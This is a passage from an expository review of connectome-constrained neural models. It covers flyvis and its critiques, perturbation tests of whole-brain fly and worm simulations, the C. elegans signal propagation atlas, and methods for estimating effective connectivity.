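One might hope to infer the parameters from recordings of activity. An obstacle is that recordings miss most neurons. Brinkman, Rieke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting how and when hidden neurons skew measured synaptic interactions*, worked out what an experimenter measures in that case. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 directly, and also excites a hidden neuron 3 that inhibits neuron 2. Added up over time, the apparent effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2 is:

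$$J_{21}^{\text{eff}} = J_{21} + \frac{J_{23}\,\gamma_3\,J_{31}}{1 - \gamma_3 J_{33}}$$

Here *J*₂₁ is the true effect of neuron 1 on neuron 2, and the other *J* terms follow the same pattern. *J*₃₃ is the effect of neuron 3's recent spikes on itself, and γ₃ is its sensitivity to input. If *J*₂₁, *J*₃₁ and γ₃ are all 1, *J*₂₃ is −0.6 and *J*₃₃ is −0.5, the apparent effect is 1 − 0.6/1.5, or 0.6.

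A different circuit can produce the same apparent effect. In this one, neuron 3 has no effect on itself, but neuron 1 excites a hidden neuron 4, which cancels a third of neuron 3's input. The apparent effect is again 1 − 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.6. Brinkman and colleagues constructed a similar pair of circuits whose effects are nearly identical, both in total and over time. They conclude that recordings from only some of a circuit's neurons are not, in general, enough to identify the whole circuit.

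A connectome would tell these two circuits apart, since only one of them has a neuron 4. But it leaves the properties of the neurons unknown. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network plays the part of the animal, and a "student" network plays the part of the model. A typical network of this kind obeys the equation:

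$$\tau\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\phi(g_j x_j + b_j)$$

The function φ turns a neuron's input *x* into its activity. The teacher and student share the connection weights *w*, which represent the connectome. The student is not given the teacher's gains *g*, which set how sharply each neuron responds, or its biases *b*, which set how active each neuron is without input.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a related theory paper, reports that a student network with the same connectome and task as its teacher often doesn't work like the teacher. The student can learn the task with different gains and biases, and its neural activity then differs from the teacher's.

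Beiran and Litwin-Kumar therefore gave the student recordings of some of the teacher's neurons, trained it to match them and checked its predictions for the rest. Recordings of a small number of neurons were enough to predict the others well above chance. This worked for teachers based on two real connectomes, the fly's compass and a circuit that controls movement in fly larvae. A student without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons.

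The number of recordings needed depends on how many independent patterns there are in the network's activity, and not on how many neurons it has. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 neurons, but each one's input is a mixture of the same three signals. The connectome specifies the mixture each neuron receives. Recording three well-chosen neurons can then reveal the three signals, and the connectome gives the input to the other 997. Recording two neurons that receive the same mixture would waste an electrode, and the theory indicates which neurons are worth recording first. (The example is simplified, because each neuron's own gain and bias are also unknown.)

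This is encouraging for anyone who has a connectome but can record only a few cells. But in these tests the teacher and student used the same equation and differed only in its parameters. A real neuron may not follow that equation, in which case no choice of gains and biases would make the student correct.

### How flyvis works

Lappalainen and colleagues' model of the fly's motion-detecting pathways, known as flyvis after its software, is the most thoroughly examined case in a real nervous system. They trained it using a connectome and a task but no recordings, so it shows how much those two constraints alone narrow the range of models that fit.

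The model covers 64 types of cell. A fly's eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets, with a column of neurons behind each one. Flyvis has 721 columns and repeats the same wiring in all of them. The voltage *V* of neuron *i* follows:

$$\tau_i\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V_i^{\text{rest}} + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}\,f(V_j) + e_i$$

The synapse count *N* comes from the connectome, and the sign σ mostly from data on which genes each cell type uses. The light input *e* reaches only the light-sensing cells. The function *f* is zero for negative voltages and equal to the voltage otherwise. Training sets the remaining quantities: the response time τ, the resting voltage and the strength α of a single synapse. Neurons of the same type share these values, which is how such a large network ends up with so few free parameters:

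| Assumption added | Parameters to find |
|---|---|
| None: any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Every column has the same wiring, and cells of one type share their properties | 3,046,355 |
| Neurons connect only to nearby columns | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the connectome exist | 55,185 |
| Strength is proportional to synapse count | 734 |

The last 734 parameters are 604 synapse strengths, 65 response times and 65 resting voltages. There are 65 response times and 65 resting voltages because the model splits one very large cell type in two.

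Lappalainen and colleagues trained the network to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image is moving. The training videos came from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion is known at every point. A second network, the decoder, converted the activity of 34 cell types into an estimate of the motion. The "digital sphinx" showed how much a trained decoder can contribute, but this one receives only the activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing one instant with another, so the fly network has to make that comparison.

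The researchers trained 50 versions because, as Lappalainen's thesis *From Connectome to Computation* explains, versions with the same wiring and the same task made different predictions for the same neurons. All 50 started from the same parameter values, so the differences presumably came from the training, which used clips in random order and randomly rotated, flipped and otherwise altered them.

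### What flyvis predicted correctly

Lappalainen and colleagues compared the predictions with results from 26 published studies, concentrating on the ten versions that estimated motion best. For example, they checked predictions of whether a cell responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Experimenters have established this preference for 32 of the cell types. The median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single version was right for 30.

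A harder test was to predict how T4 and T5 cells respond. These are the first cells in the pathway to respond to motion in a particular direction, and each type has four subtypes that prefer different directions. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones. The ensemble correctly predicted this difference, and also that the input cells to T4 and T5 have no preferred direction. It got some details wrong, including how Tm4, one of T5's input cells, responds to a brief flash.

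The predictions of direction preferences are better evidence for the training than the predictions of brightness preferences. Networks with the fly's wiring but random parameters also predicted brightness preferences accurately, so these preferences follow largely from the connections and their signs. The random networks predicted direction preferences poorly, as did trained networks built with the connections between cell types but not the detailed pattern from cell to cell. Accurate direction predictions therefore required both the detailed connectome and training on the task.

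### Fifty versions, three answers

Some of the disagreement between versions is harmless because it only rescales voltages, which are in arbitrary units, and doesn't change which stimuli a cell prefers. For any cell type other than the light sensors, a modeller could double its resting voltage and the strength of all its inputs, which would double its voltage at every moment. Halving the strength of all its outputs would then leave every other neuron unaffected, and the decoder can make the same correction. Flyvis has 57 such cell types, counting the split one twice, so at least 57 combinations of its parameters can't be identified from the motion estimates.

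Other disagreements concern what the cells do. When Lappalainen and colleagues grouped the 50 versions by how the subtype T4c responded to natural videos, they found three clusters:

| Direction T4c prefers | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Up, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The clusters use different mechanisms. T4c detects motion by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from one side. Two of its inhibitory input cells, Mi4 and Mi9, lie on opposite sides. In real flies, Mi4 prefers brightening and Mi9 prefers dimming. In the versions where T4c prefers downward motion, the two cells have swapped preferences, which reverses the direction T4c detects.

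A single measurement can therefore remove much of the uncertainty. Knowing that T4c prefers upward motion lets an experimenter discard the other two clusters, and the remaining versions also have the right preferences for Mi4 and Mi9. This is expected from Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory, in which information about one cell also constrains others when the connectome is known.

Without such a recording, a modeller could choose between the clusters by task performance, as Lappalainen and colleagues suggest. Across the 50 versions, those that estimated motion better also tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60. But the upward cluster's error was only 0.4 percent lower than the downward cluster's, which is a small margin for deciding how a circuit works.

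### Does the best performer have the right circuit?

Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, trained new ensembles under nominally identical conditions. The new models performed the task about equally well, but the cluster of models with the lowest error did not reliably have the tuning that experimenters measure in flies. Small changes in performance changed how the clusters ranked. Karaneen and colleagues conclude that task error alone cannot identify the mechanism.

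This is consistent with the original correlation, since better versions can be more realistic on average even if the very best one is wrong. But it removes the most convenient way to choose a version when no recordings are available. The choice of task adds more uncertainty. Pei, Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) report in *Task choice influences single-neuron tuning predictions in connectome-constrained modeling* that it affects the tuning such a model predicts.

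Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, ran a wider set of tests on the 50 released versions of Flyvis. One test counted how many T4 and T5 subtypes preferred a direction within 45 degrees of the real one. Each version has eight of these subtypes, and 190 of the 400 met the criterion, compared with about 100 expected from guessing. Among the ten versions with the lowest recorded error, 51 of 80 did. Flyvis is clearly better than chance, but the agreement reported for the best versions does not extend to the whole ensemble.

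The ranking itself is also uncertain. Dhawan found that the released files do not record how the error scores were calculated or which clips each version trained on. In the most likely reconstruction, the training clips overlap with 11 of the 16 clips in the original evaluation set, so a low error score might partly reflect memorised clips.

The next tests used visual illusions. In reverse-phi, a striped pattern moves in steps, and its light and dark stripes swap at each step. People and flies see it moving backwards. Between 1 and 46 of the 50 versions of flyvis also responded as if it were moving backwards, depending on the width and speed of the stripes. Some of the slow patterns were hard for the model even without the swap. Dhawan also trained conventional image-processing networks, which have no fly wiring, on the same motion task, and they reversed under some conditions too. The reversal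 is therefore not good evidence that flyvis detects motion the way a fly does.

The other illusion gave a clearer result. When flies see a stationary pattern whose brightness repeatedly rises gradually and drops sharply across it, they turn as if it were moving, a response that depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted in advance that at least 35 versions would signal motion in the direction flies turn, and that this direction would flip when the pattern was reversed. Three versions gave the right direction for each orientation of the pattern, but none did for both. Training on optic flow may have taught the network to ignore still images, although Dhawan did not test this. The simulation also used approximate brightness levels and left out the fly's eye movements, either of which might have affected the result.

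### Which cells does each version need?

Dhawan also silenced T4 and T5 in the model and checked how many of eight moving patterns each version still decoded as before. A separate search asked which cell types were enough to preserve a version's own T4 and T5 tuning when the others were silent:

| Result | Versions, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| T4 and T5 silenced: at most 2 of 8 patterns decoded as before | 40 |
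| T4 and T5 silenced: 3 or 4 patterns decoded as before | 8 |
| T4 and T5 silenced: at least 6 patterns decoded as before | 2 |
| Textbook motion pathway alone preserves most of the tuning | 4 |
| Search finds up to 15 cell types that, added to a basic core, preserve most of the tuning | 25 |

Most versions depend on T4 and T5, but a few work almost normally without them. The silencing test is slightly ambiguous, because T4 and T5 supply 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs. A version might fail the test because its decoder needs those cells, even if its motion circuit doesn't.

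The search does not use the decoder, and its results differed more between versions. Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets, but Mi4 was in only 17 and Mi9 in 16, although both belong to the textbook pathway. The search adds one cell type at a time, so it can miss combinations that work. It also compares each version with itself, so a version with the wrong preferred directions could still pass. Even so, a researcher who analyzed one version and published its circuit could have reached a different conclusion with another. Dhawan recommends treating a finding from one trained version as applying only to that version.

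Lappalainen and colleagues treat agreement across the ensemble as a measure of confidence in a prediction. That is reasonable for uncertainty from the free parameters, but it doesn't cover errors that all the versions share, such as any caused by their common wiring, simplified neurons or task. On the stationary pattern, nearly all the versions gave the same result, which didn't match the fly's.

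The most useful new stimuli are those for which the remaining versions make different predictions. If half of them predict that a cell will respond to a pattern and half predict that it will not, showing the pattern to a fly rules out half the versions. Dhawan suggests designing stimuli this way, which would be more efficient than testing predictions that all the versions share.

### Synthetic brains with known answers

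The simZFish experiment tested forecasting programs on an artificial animal with a known circuit. Researchers can similarly use other synthetic brains to check whether a method recovers the right parameters.

To investigate when their approach should succeed, Lappalainen and colleagues built networks that recognise handwritten digits and treated them as brains. For each network, they made a copy with the same wiring but unknown parameters, trained the copy to recognise digits, and compared the responses of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10 percent of the possible connections and 0.38 when they had 80 percent. A sparse network has fewer unknown connection strengths, and so fewer ways of doing the task. When the copies also received noisy estimates of those strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

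Real brains are sparsely connected, and synapse counts give some information about connection strength, so this helps explain why flyvis works as well as it does. But the digit networks were feedforward, so signals passed through them in only one direction. Flyvis and the fly have many loops, which give a circuit more ways to produce the same output.

*Graph Neural Networks Recover Interpretable Circuit Models from Neural Activity* uses flyvis itself as the synthetic brain. It describes a network trained on the simulated activity of 13,741 flyvis neurons with 434,122 connections. The network recovered the wiring and the rules governing the neurons, and it correctly predicted the effects of removing connections. This shows that activity can contain enough information to identify a large circuit, at least when one simple equation describes every neuron.

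As of December 2025, Carboncopies was preparing to launch the Brain Emulation Challenge, a competition that would make such tests routine (Carboncopies, 2025). The organisers generate synthetic brains with known ground truth, along with datasets like those an experimenter might collect. Competitors try to reconstruct the brain from the data, and the organisers compare the result with the original to find where the method went wrong. The challenge is modelled on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that gave computer-vision researchers a common test. Carboncopies argues that neuroscience needs a common test because no working model of any brain has been validated, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

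Researchers learn more when a method fails a synthetic test than when it passes. A method that cannot recover an artificial circuit from clean data is unlikely to recover a real one from messy data. But passing may depend on assumptions that are true of the artificial brain and not of a real one, such as the absence of neuromodulators. Competitors could also tune their methods to the quirks of the generator, so the organisers would need to vary how they build the synthetic brains and keep some of the brains hidden.

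### Is a unique answer the wrong demand?

Crabs with different ion channels produce the same rhythm, so there is no single correct set of parameters for "the crab". A defender of degenerate models can argue that searching for one is a mistake, and that modellers should aim for a population of models that varies as animals do. On this view, the 450,000 lobster-like circuits describe the species better than any one of them does.

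Simulations by Fyon and colleagues show how a nervous system could function despite this variation. They built 200 networks to control a four-legged gait, with the same wiring but conductances that varied up to fivefold. Switching from a gallop to a trot required a neuromodulator to change how certain neurons fired. Applying the same fixed change to every neuron is unreliable because neurons that behave alike can respond to it differently. When a controller instead adjusted each neuron according to its current state, the networks switched gait reliably. If animals have similar controls, their exact conductances may matter less than the rule that regulates them, and many connectome-based models leave that rule out.

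The reply is right about parameters, but it does not justify every disagreement between models. Models in an ensemble can differ because real animals vary or because of what the modellers don't know. The flyvis versions whose T4c cells prefer downward motion are wrong, rather than examples of an unusual kind of healthy fly, and a recording from T4c is enough to rule them out. Feather and colleagues' stricter test, in which models should differ from one another as much as real animals do, helps to distinguish the two causes. The T4c predictions differ much more than real animals do, and the excess comes from missing constraints.

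A population of models is also not enough to emulate one particular animal. That animal has one set of conductances at any given time, even if another set would produce the same rhythm. The difference may be invisible while conditions stay the same, but two neurons with the same resting behaviour can react in opposite ways to a drug that blocks one type of channel. A model fitted only to the resting rhythm cannot predict which reaction this animal will have.

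## What do experiments that disturb the nervous system add?

Two models can fit the same recordings but predict different effects from silencing one neuron. Researchers can test these predictions by silencing that neuron in a living animal. Such deliberate changes, called perturbations, include killing neurons with a laser, switching them on or off with light, and disabling a gene they need. Perturbations test a model's internal causes more directly than recordings do, and Zanichelli and colleagues want any standard evaluation of brain emulations to include them.

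### Three circuits with the same correlations

Suppose an experimenter records neurons A, B and C. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. One explanation is a chain in which A drives B and B drives C. If each neuron's activity has a standard deviation of 1, the chain is:

$$B = 0.8A + \text{noise}, \qquad C = 0.5B + \text{noise}$$

The correlation between A and C is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, exactly as recorded. But B might instead drive both A and C:

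$$A = 0.8B + \text{noise}, \qquad C = 0.5B + \text{noise}$$

This circuit also gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. So does a chain running the other way, from C to B to A. A longer recording would only measure the same three correlations more precisely. The order in which the neurons become active might help, but calcium imaging is often too slow to show it.

Now suppose the experimenter uses light to raise one neuron's activity by one standard deviation. The circuits predict different average changes in the other two:

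| Circuit | Drive A | Drive B | Drive C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | B +0.8, C +0.4 | C +0.5 | No change |
| B → A and B → C | No change | A +0.8, C +0.5 | No change |
| C → B → A | No change | A +0.8 | B +0.5, A +0.4 |

If C rises by 0.4 when the experimenter drives A, only the first circuit fits the result. If C doesn't change, driving B distinguishes between the other two. The method works because the experimenter decides when the light comes on, so the light is unrelated to anything else that might be driving the neurons.

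### A fair perturbation test

Before the experiment, the modeller should freeze the model and write down what it predicts for each perturbation and which results would count as failures. The experimenter should then perturb neurons whose perturbation data were not used to build or tune the model. All the responses to stimulating a given neuron should be held out together, rather than a few random trials, because if a model has been fitted to twenty responses to stimulating neuron A, the twenty-first is nearly a repeat.

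The score should cover the direction of each effect, its size, and whether the model correctly predicts which perturbations do nothing. Otherwise, a model in which every neuron affects every other would get credit for finding all the real effects without being penalized for false ones. It is harder to show that a perturbation has no effect than to show that it has one, because a few trials without a clear response may only mean that the experiment was too small. The experimenter needs enough data to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

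The model also has to beat a simple baseline. Most perturbations have no visible effect on a given behaviour, so a rule that always predicts "no effect" can be right most of the time. Other useful baselines are predictions based on the number of synapses between two neurons and predictions from a simulation with rewired connections.

Perturbing only the model, such as by silencing the T4 and T5 neurons in flyvis, shows what the model depends on. The perturbation becomes a test of the model when someone makes the same change in a fly and compares the results.

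### Killing the worm's touch neurons

Biologists used perturbations to work out circuits long before they had whole-brain models. *Deciphering neural circuits for Caenorhabditis elegans behavior by computations and perturbations* (2019) lists the usual methods as genetic mutations and laser ablation, which kills chosen cells with a laser.

The classic ablations tested the worm's response to gentle touch. A worm touched near the head backs away, and a worm touched near the tail moves forwards. In the 1980s, Martin Chalfie and colleagues killed ALM and AVM, the touch neurons that serve the front of the body, and the worms stopped responding to touch near the head. Killing the PLM neurons removed the response to touch near the tail. Each operation left the other response in place, so the worms had not become too weak to move.

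These results are a good test of a simulated worm if the modellers have not already used them to build it. According to the Asterisk essay, a 2004 model from Hiroshima University responded to virtual pokes on the head, but the researchers had used machine learning to find parameters that produced this response. Poking the model again would therefore have told them little. A better test would have been to delete the touch neurons one type at a time and compare the results with real ablations.

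### Testing the fly brain model in living flies

Shiu and colleagues carried out the most extensive perturbation tests of a whole-brain model so far. They tuned the model's one free parameter, synaptic strength, to the response of the feeding motor neuron MN9 to sugar, then used the same value for other tastes and for grooming.

To find the neurons that matter for feeding, the team first simulated sugar on the fly's mouthparts and listed the 200 neurons that responded most. They activated each one in the model to see whether it could make MN9 fire. They then stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons again and deleted the output of each of the 200 in turn. If MN9's firing fell by at least 20 percent at any of eight levels of sugar input, they counted that neuron as required. In the model, 47 of the 200 could make MN9 fire, and 14 of those were also required.

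The researchers compared predictions like these with flies. They activated neurons with CsChrimson, silenced them with GtACR1, and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis:

| Perturbation | Prediction | Result in flies |
|---|---|---|
| Activate ten cell types known to trigger feeding | Eight trigger it | All ten do |
| Silence five cell types known to be required for the response to sugar | Three reduce MN9's firing by more than 20 percent | All five are required |
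| Activate each of 106 cell types in the feeding region | 11 trigger feeding movements | 10 of the 11 did, and so did 4 of the other 95 |
| Silence six cell types predicted to be required for the response to water | All reduce it | Five did |
| Silence five other cell types that respond to water in the model | None reduces it much | One did |
| Activate the Ir94e taste neurons | They suppress feeding on weak sugar but don't abolish it on strong sugar | Both predictions held |
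| Activate two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae | Only one group strongly drives the grooming neuron aBN1 | Only that group did |

The results for the ten feeding types, including the five required for the response to sugar, had already been published, some by the same researchers. The comparisons are fair because the team did not tune the model to those results, but they were not predictions of unknown results.

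The Ir94e prediction is more impressive. Earlier work had suggested that these neurons help attract flies to low concentrations of salt, so a researcher might have expected them to promote feeding. The model correctly predicted that they inhibit feeding. It also correctly predicted that activating bitter-sensing neurons would abolish the response even to strong sugar, while activating Ir94e neurons would not.

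The grooming result shows what a simulation can add to a wiring map. The two groups of antennal neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto aBN1, so we might expect both to drive it. In the model, the second group does not, because it also activates three neurons that inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the model let the second group drive aBN1, but Shiu and colleagues had not yet tried this in flies.

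The connection weights also mattered. With the real weights, moderate sugar input made MN9 fire in every simulation. When the researchers shuffled the weights across the brain, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. But a complete shuffle is an easy control to beat, for the same reason that a fully random network is.

Some of the model's wrong predictions had identifiable causes. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom inhibits a neuron that suppresses feeding. The model misses this because its neurons are silent at rest, so Phantom has no activity to inhibit. Another type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that the model leaves out. Disabling a gene that Usnea would need to make neuropeptides had the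 same effect on feeding as silencing the cells.

### What the 91 and 95 percent figures count

The model's accuracy comes out at 91 or 95 percent, depending on which tests are counted. The 91 percent is the share of all 164 tested predictions that agreed with experiments. The 95 percent comes from the activation of 106 cell types alone, in which the model was right about 101:

| | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
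|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted none | 4 | 91 |

Only 14 of the 106 cell types made flies extend the proboscis, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would have been right for 92 types, or 87 percent. The model found 10 of the 14, or 71 percent. This is still much better than chance, since 11 types picked at random would have included only one or two of the 14.

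The activation experiment supplied most of the 164 predictions. Without it, Shiu and colleagues report 84 percent accuracy, or about 49 of the remaining 58. That is a better measure of the model, because the remaining tests are not mostly of cell types that do nothing.

The paper also reports a second 95 percent figure, the share of the model's predictions that stayed the same when the team made every synapse 30 percent stronger. That change lowered the model's accuracy to 88 percent, and making synapses 30 percent weaker lowered it to 85 percent. The results therefore do not depend on an exact value of synapse strength, the model's free parameter.

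These percentages cover two circuits, for feeding and grooming, and mostly measure whether an effect occurred rather than how large it was. Nobody measured how fast the light made each neuron fire, so the researchers had to choose a rate for the model. They chose 50 spikes a second. At 200, the model wrongly predicted feeding for five more cell types.

### The same parameters in another fly

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) applied the parameters of Shiu and colleagues' model to a different fly's connectome, which includes the nerve cord. They chose 15 pathways whose role in behaviour earlier experiments had established. For each, they wrote down the measurement and the pass mark before running the simulation. They also ran the simulation without stimulation, and again on a network with degree-preserving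 rewiring. To pass, a pathway had to work in the real wiring, fail in the rewired network and match the animal's behaviour by the preset criterion.

Seven pathways passed, including the effects of sugar and bitter taste on MN9, the route from neurons that detect approaching objects to the escape neuron called the giant fibre, and a command for grooming with the front legs.

The sugar response was weak, however. MN9 fired only 1.9 times a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times a second. Shiu and colleagues had tuned the original model to respond strongly to that same input. A value tuned on one fly's map evidently does not work as well on another's, whether because the flies differ or because the maps were made differently.

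Failures again suggested that the model was missing some biology. The giant fibre fired correctly, but the motor neuron that triggers the jump did not respond. In real flies, gap junctions connect these two cells, but the connectome does not include gap junctions. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand, equivalent to about 104 synapses on each side, the motor neuron responded. They rightly did not count this as a pass, because they added the connection after seeing the failure.

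Two of the seven passes are weaker evidence than they seem. When a real fly's steering neuron DNa02 is active on one side, the fly turns towards that side. The model passed because it produced stronger activity in the leg motor neurons on the stimulated side, which was all the test required. But when the researchers connected the model to a body, stronger activity on one side turned the simulated fly away from that side. The same problem affects PFL3, another steering type. A test of an effect's direction therefore has to include the resulting behaviour.

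The study also suggests a simple baseline for later simulations. Every pathway onto an identified neuron that supplied at least 2 percent of its target's input worked at some level of stimulation, and those that supplied 0.03 percent or less did not. If counting synapses predicts the results this well, a simulation needs to predict something that counting gets wrong, such as the failure of one antennal group to drive aBN1.

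### An atlas of signals in the worm

The fly experiments tested selected pathways, whereas Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tried to measure how every neuron in a worm's head affects every other. They immobilised 113 worms and used a narrowly focused laser to activate one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm, while filming calcium activity across the head. Coloured markers let them identify each neuron and combine results from different worms.

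Randi and colleagues recorded 186 of the 188 neurons in the head and measured 23,433 pairs, about two thirds of the possible pairs there. Of the measured pairs, 1,310, or 6 percent, showed a response reliable enough to count as a functional connection. They used a separate test to identify pairs with reliably no response, and left the remaining pairs undecided. A functional connection can run through several intermediate neurons, so it does not imply a synapse between the two neurons in the pair.

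To compare the atlas with anatomy, the team built a simulation from the worm's connectome, with signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about timing. They activated each neuron in the simulation and predicted the response of every other. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the overall agreement was poor. *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average response for every pair, was below 0. Many neurons joined by a synapse showed no functional connection, and some neurons responded strongly to others that the simulation predicted would barely affect them.

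Wrong guesses about synaptic strength could explain such a mismatch. Randi and colleagues therefore fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, using only connections in the connectome. The agreement improved but remained poor, which suggested that some signals were not travelling through the wiring.

Neurons can also release neuropeptides and other molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells the neurons don't touch. This release requires a protein called UNC-31, so the team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked it. These worms had fewer functional connections, and their responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, one neuron reliably responded to the other in normal worms but reliably did not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside the wiring. Their signals travelled about as fast as those between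 other pairs, sometimes in under a second.

For example, the neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, but activating it excited three types of neuron that carry receptors for the neuropeptides RID makes. These responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The shortest anatomical routes from RID to these cells all rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four worm connectomes.

The mutant worms lack UNC-31 throughout their lives and in every neuron, so their nervous systems may differ in other ways, which weakens the evidence from them. The simulation's simplified equations probably also account for part of the mismatch. Still, the synapses that carried no detectable signal are evidence against inferring function directly from wiring, whether or not a simulation is used.

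Randi and colleagues also tried to predict which neurons are active together without stimulation. Predictions from the measured responses were more accurate than those from the connectome. However, they measured the atlas in worms whose added genes made them sluggish. These worms crawled at about 0.02 millimetres a second under the conditions of the experiment, compared with 0.15 in ordinary worms.

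### Using the atlas to test other models

The atlas gives modellers a standard set of perturbations. The model in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* combines the connectome with recordings made during optogenetic stimulation. In this linear model, each neuron's next activity is a weighted sum of current activity plus random noise, and most synaptic weights are zero. A model fitted to some stimulation experiments has to be tested on others.

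The difficulty of that test depends on how researchers divide the atlas into training and test data. Most worm neurons come in left and right pairs with similar wiring and activity, so a model trained on responses to stimulating the left neuron can easily predict responses to stimulating the right one. A stricter test would hold out both neurons in a pair and use recordings from worms that supplied no training data.

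*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* compares a simulated map with the atlas from real worms for a core group of neurons controlling forward and backward crawling. The simulated map uses each neuron's steady level during continuous stimulation, while the atlas averages the response over the 30 seconds after a pulse lasting half a second or less. The comparison can therefore show whether the signs and the general pattern agree, but a difference in size might come from the difference in measurement. A comparison like this is a held-out test only if the atlas was not used to build the model.

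### Has anyone tested the predicted walking circuit?

Perturbing a model can also suggest where to look in the animal. In *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons that produce the rhythm of a fly's steps. They used the nerve-cord connectome to simulate 4,604 neurons connected with the front legs. They drew the neurons' unknown properties at random from plausible ranges, rather than tuning them, and repeated each simulation many times.

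The team activated 933 descending neurons one at a time with constant input. Only 37 produced a strong rhythm in the leg motor neurons. DNb08 and DNg100 were among the best, and other researchers had already shown that DNg100 triggers walking. The team then removed neurons from the simulated nerve cord one by one, keeping each removal only if the rhythm survived. In 62 percent of 1,024 attempts, this left the same three neurons: two excitatory cells, E1 and E2, and an inhibitory cell, I1. E1 excites E2, E2 excites I1, and I1 shuts both excitatory cells down after a delay, which lets the cycle start again.

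Experiments in living flies have tested the predictions about descending neurons. In the model, stronger input to DNg100 made the rhythm faster. Pugliese and colleagues activated DNg100 in seven headless flies on a treadmill, and the flies stepped faster under the brightest light than under the dimmest. Activating DNb08 produced rhythmic leg movements, as predicted.

Neither experiment manipulated E1, E2 or I1. Many circuits could turn a constant command from DNg100 into steps, so these results support the simulation but don't show that these are the right three neurons. A direct test would be to activate DNg100 while silencing E1 or E2. If the simulation is right, the rhythm should stop. I1 is a less certain target, because when the same procedure was run on a second fly's connectome, the resulting circuit usually included E1 and E2 but had a different inhibitory neuron and an additional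 excitatory one.

Independent evidence has since come from another team, whose work is described in The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026). The team traced connections from neurons that make headless flies walk or stop, and arrived at a circuit of five neurons, one of which is also in the predicted trio. The two circuits agree only partially at best, and neither group knows exactly why the other neurons differ. The predicted circuit also fails to coordinate the left and right legs, so it cannot be the whole mechanism for walking.

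### The fly "effectome"

A connectome shows which neurons can affect each other. In *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) propose measuring how strongly neurons actually affect each other, and call the result the effectome. Their method uses the laser that activates the neurons as an instrumental variable, a tool from statistics.

Suppose neuron *X* may affect neuron *Y*, and both receive input *Z* from a neuron nobody is recording. The brightness of the laser, *L*, varies at random:

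$$X = \alpha L + Z, \qquad Y = \beta X + \gamma Z$$

The goal is to find β, the effect of *X* on *Y*. Fitting a straight line to *X* and *Y* gives β + γ var(*Z*)/var(*X*), which is wrong whenever the hidden input reaches both. If β is 0, α and γ are 1, and *L* and *Z* vary equally, the line has a slope of 0.5, although *X* has no effect at all. Because the laser is unrelated to *Z*, the experimenter can use it to remove the error:

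$$\frac{\text{cov}(L,Y)}{\text{cov}(L,X)} = \beta$$

A fly's brain has more than ten billion possible pairs of neurons, too many to estimate the effects between them this way from scratch. Only about 0.01 percent of these pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues use the connectome as a starting assumption. They assume no effect between neurons without a synapse and an effect proportional to synapse count between the rest, then revise both assumptions to fit the data. In a simulation of 121,327 neurons, starting from the connectome reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data.

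The simulation favoured the method because its true effects were a distorted version of the connectome. The worm atlas suggests that some neurons affect each other strongly without synapses between them. The method would eventually find such effects in a fly, but it would need much more data to overcome its initial assumption that effects follow the wiring. Pospisil and colleagues also use the wiring to decide which circuits to measure first, so a circuit that relies on neuropeptides might be measured late. Because the model is linear, it describes the effects around one state of the brain, and those effects may change when the fly is hungry or asleep.

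### The plan to perturb every worm neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, argue that the worm is the one animal in which researchers could perturb everything. They want to measure each neuron's input-output function, the rule that determines its activity from the activity of all the cells that influence it. A simulation would combine these rules with a model of the body. Haspel and colleagues say a group of perhaps 1,000 varied simulated worms should then respond to any stimulation as a group of real worms does.

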